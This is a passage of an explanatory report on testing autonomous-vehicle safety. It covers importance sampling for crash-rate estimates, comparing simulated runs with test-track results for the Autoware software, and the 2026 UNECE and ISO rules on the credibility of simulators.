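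These scenarios don't show how often crashes happen on the road, because the researchers chose how many to make. With another generator, *RADE* (2025), changing the risk setting and the amount of traffic raises the average crash rate from 7.3 to 88.9 per cent. A planner that crashes in 10 per cent of such scenarios could be safer on the road than one that crashes in 5 per cent, if the first planner gets into dangerous situations less often.

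Dangerous scenarios can give a crash rate if the tester knows how much more common they are in the test than on the road. This method is called importance sampling. If scenario $x_i$ has probability $p(x_i)$ in ordinary traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the test, the estimated crash rate over $n$ runs is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the AV crashes in run $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one real trip in 10,000, but the tester includes it in one run in ten. Each crash after a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 runs produce 200 such crashes, the estimated rate is $200 \times 0.001 / 10{,}000$, or two crashes per 100,000 trips.

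In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, this approach was several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary simulation and equally accurate. However, accuracy here means accuracy for the simulated traffic. If real cut-ins are three times as common as the tester assumes, the estimate is too low by a factor of three, no matter how many runs the tester adds.

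In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend using both preset scenarios, to check whether an AV has basic skills such as responding to a cut-in, and importance sampling, to estimate its crash rate in simulated traffic.

### The same software in simulation and in a real car

The second part of that study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applied these tests to Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. It reports that the software had 6 of the 14 skills tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate.

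Such totals are informative about Autoware but don't show how well the simulator predicts what a real car will do. Measuring that requires comparing the simulated and real results test by test. Suppose the software fails 10 of 100 tests in simulation and 10 of the same 100 on the track. If the same ten tests fail in both, the simulator predicted every real failure. If no test fails in both, the results still match on 80 tests, but the simulator predicted none of the real failures.

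Track tests can check the simulator's braking distances and software delays, but not whether its simulated road users behave like real people, because there are no members of the public on the track. Checking that behaviour requires driving the same software on ordinary roads and comparing the rates of fairly common events, such as hard braking by the car behind, with those in the simulator. If such an event happens once every 100 miles, about 9,600 miles of driving would measure its rate to within 20 per cent.

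### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must document a case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and must continue to monitor it after approval. They must also show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, as UN News (2026) reports.

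Simulation can't replace other testing under these rules. The proposal for a parallel global technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, requires virtual, track and real-world tests. Further guidance is still in draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* covers how to assess a simulator's credibility, among other subjects.

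In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy and suitable for evaluating automated driving. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as a common method for developers, test organisations and regulators. Manufacturers need track and road tests anyway, so they could design some to match simulated tests exactly and use the results to check the simulator.
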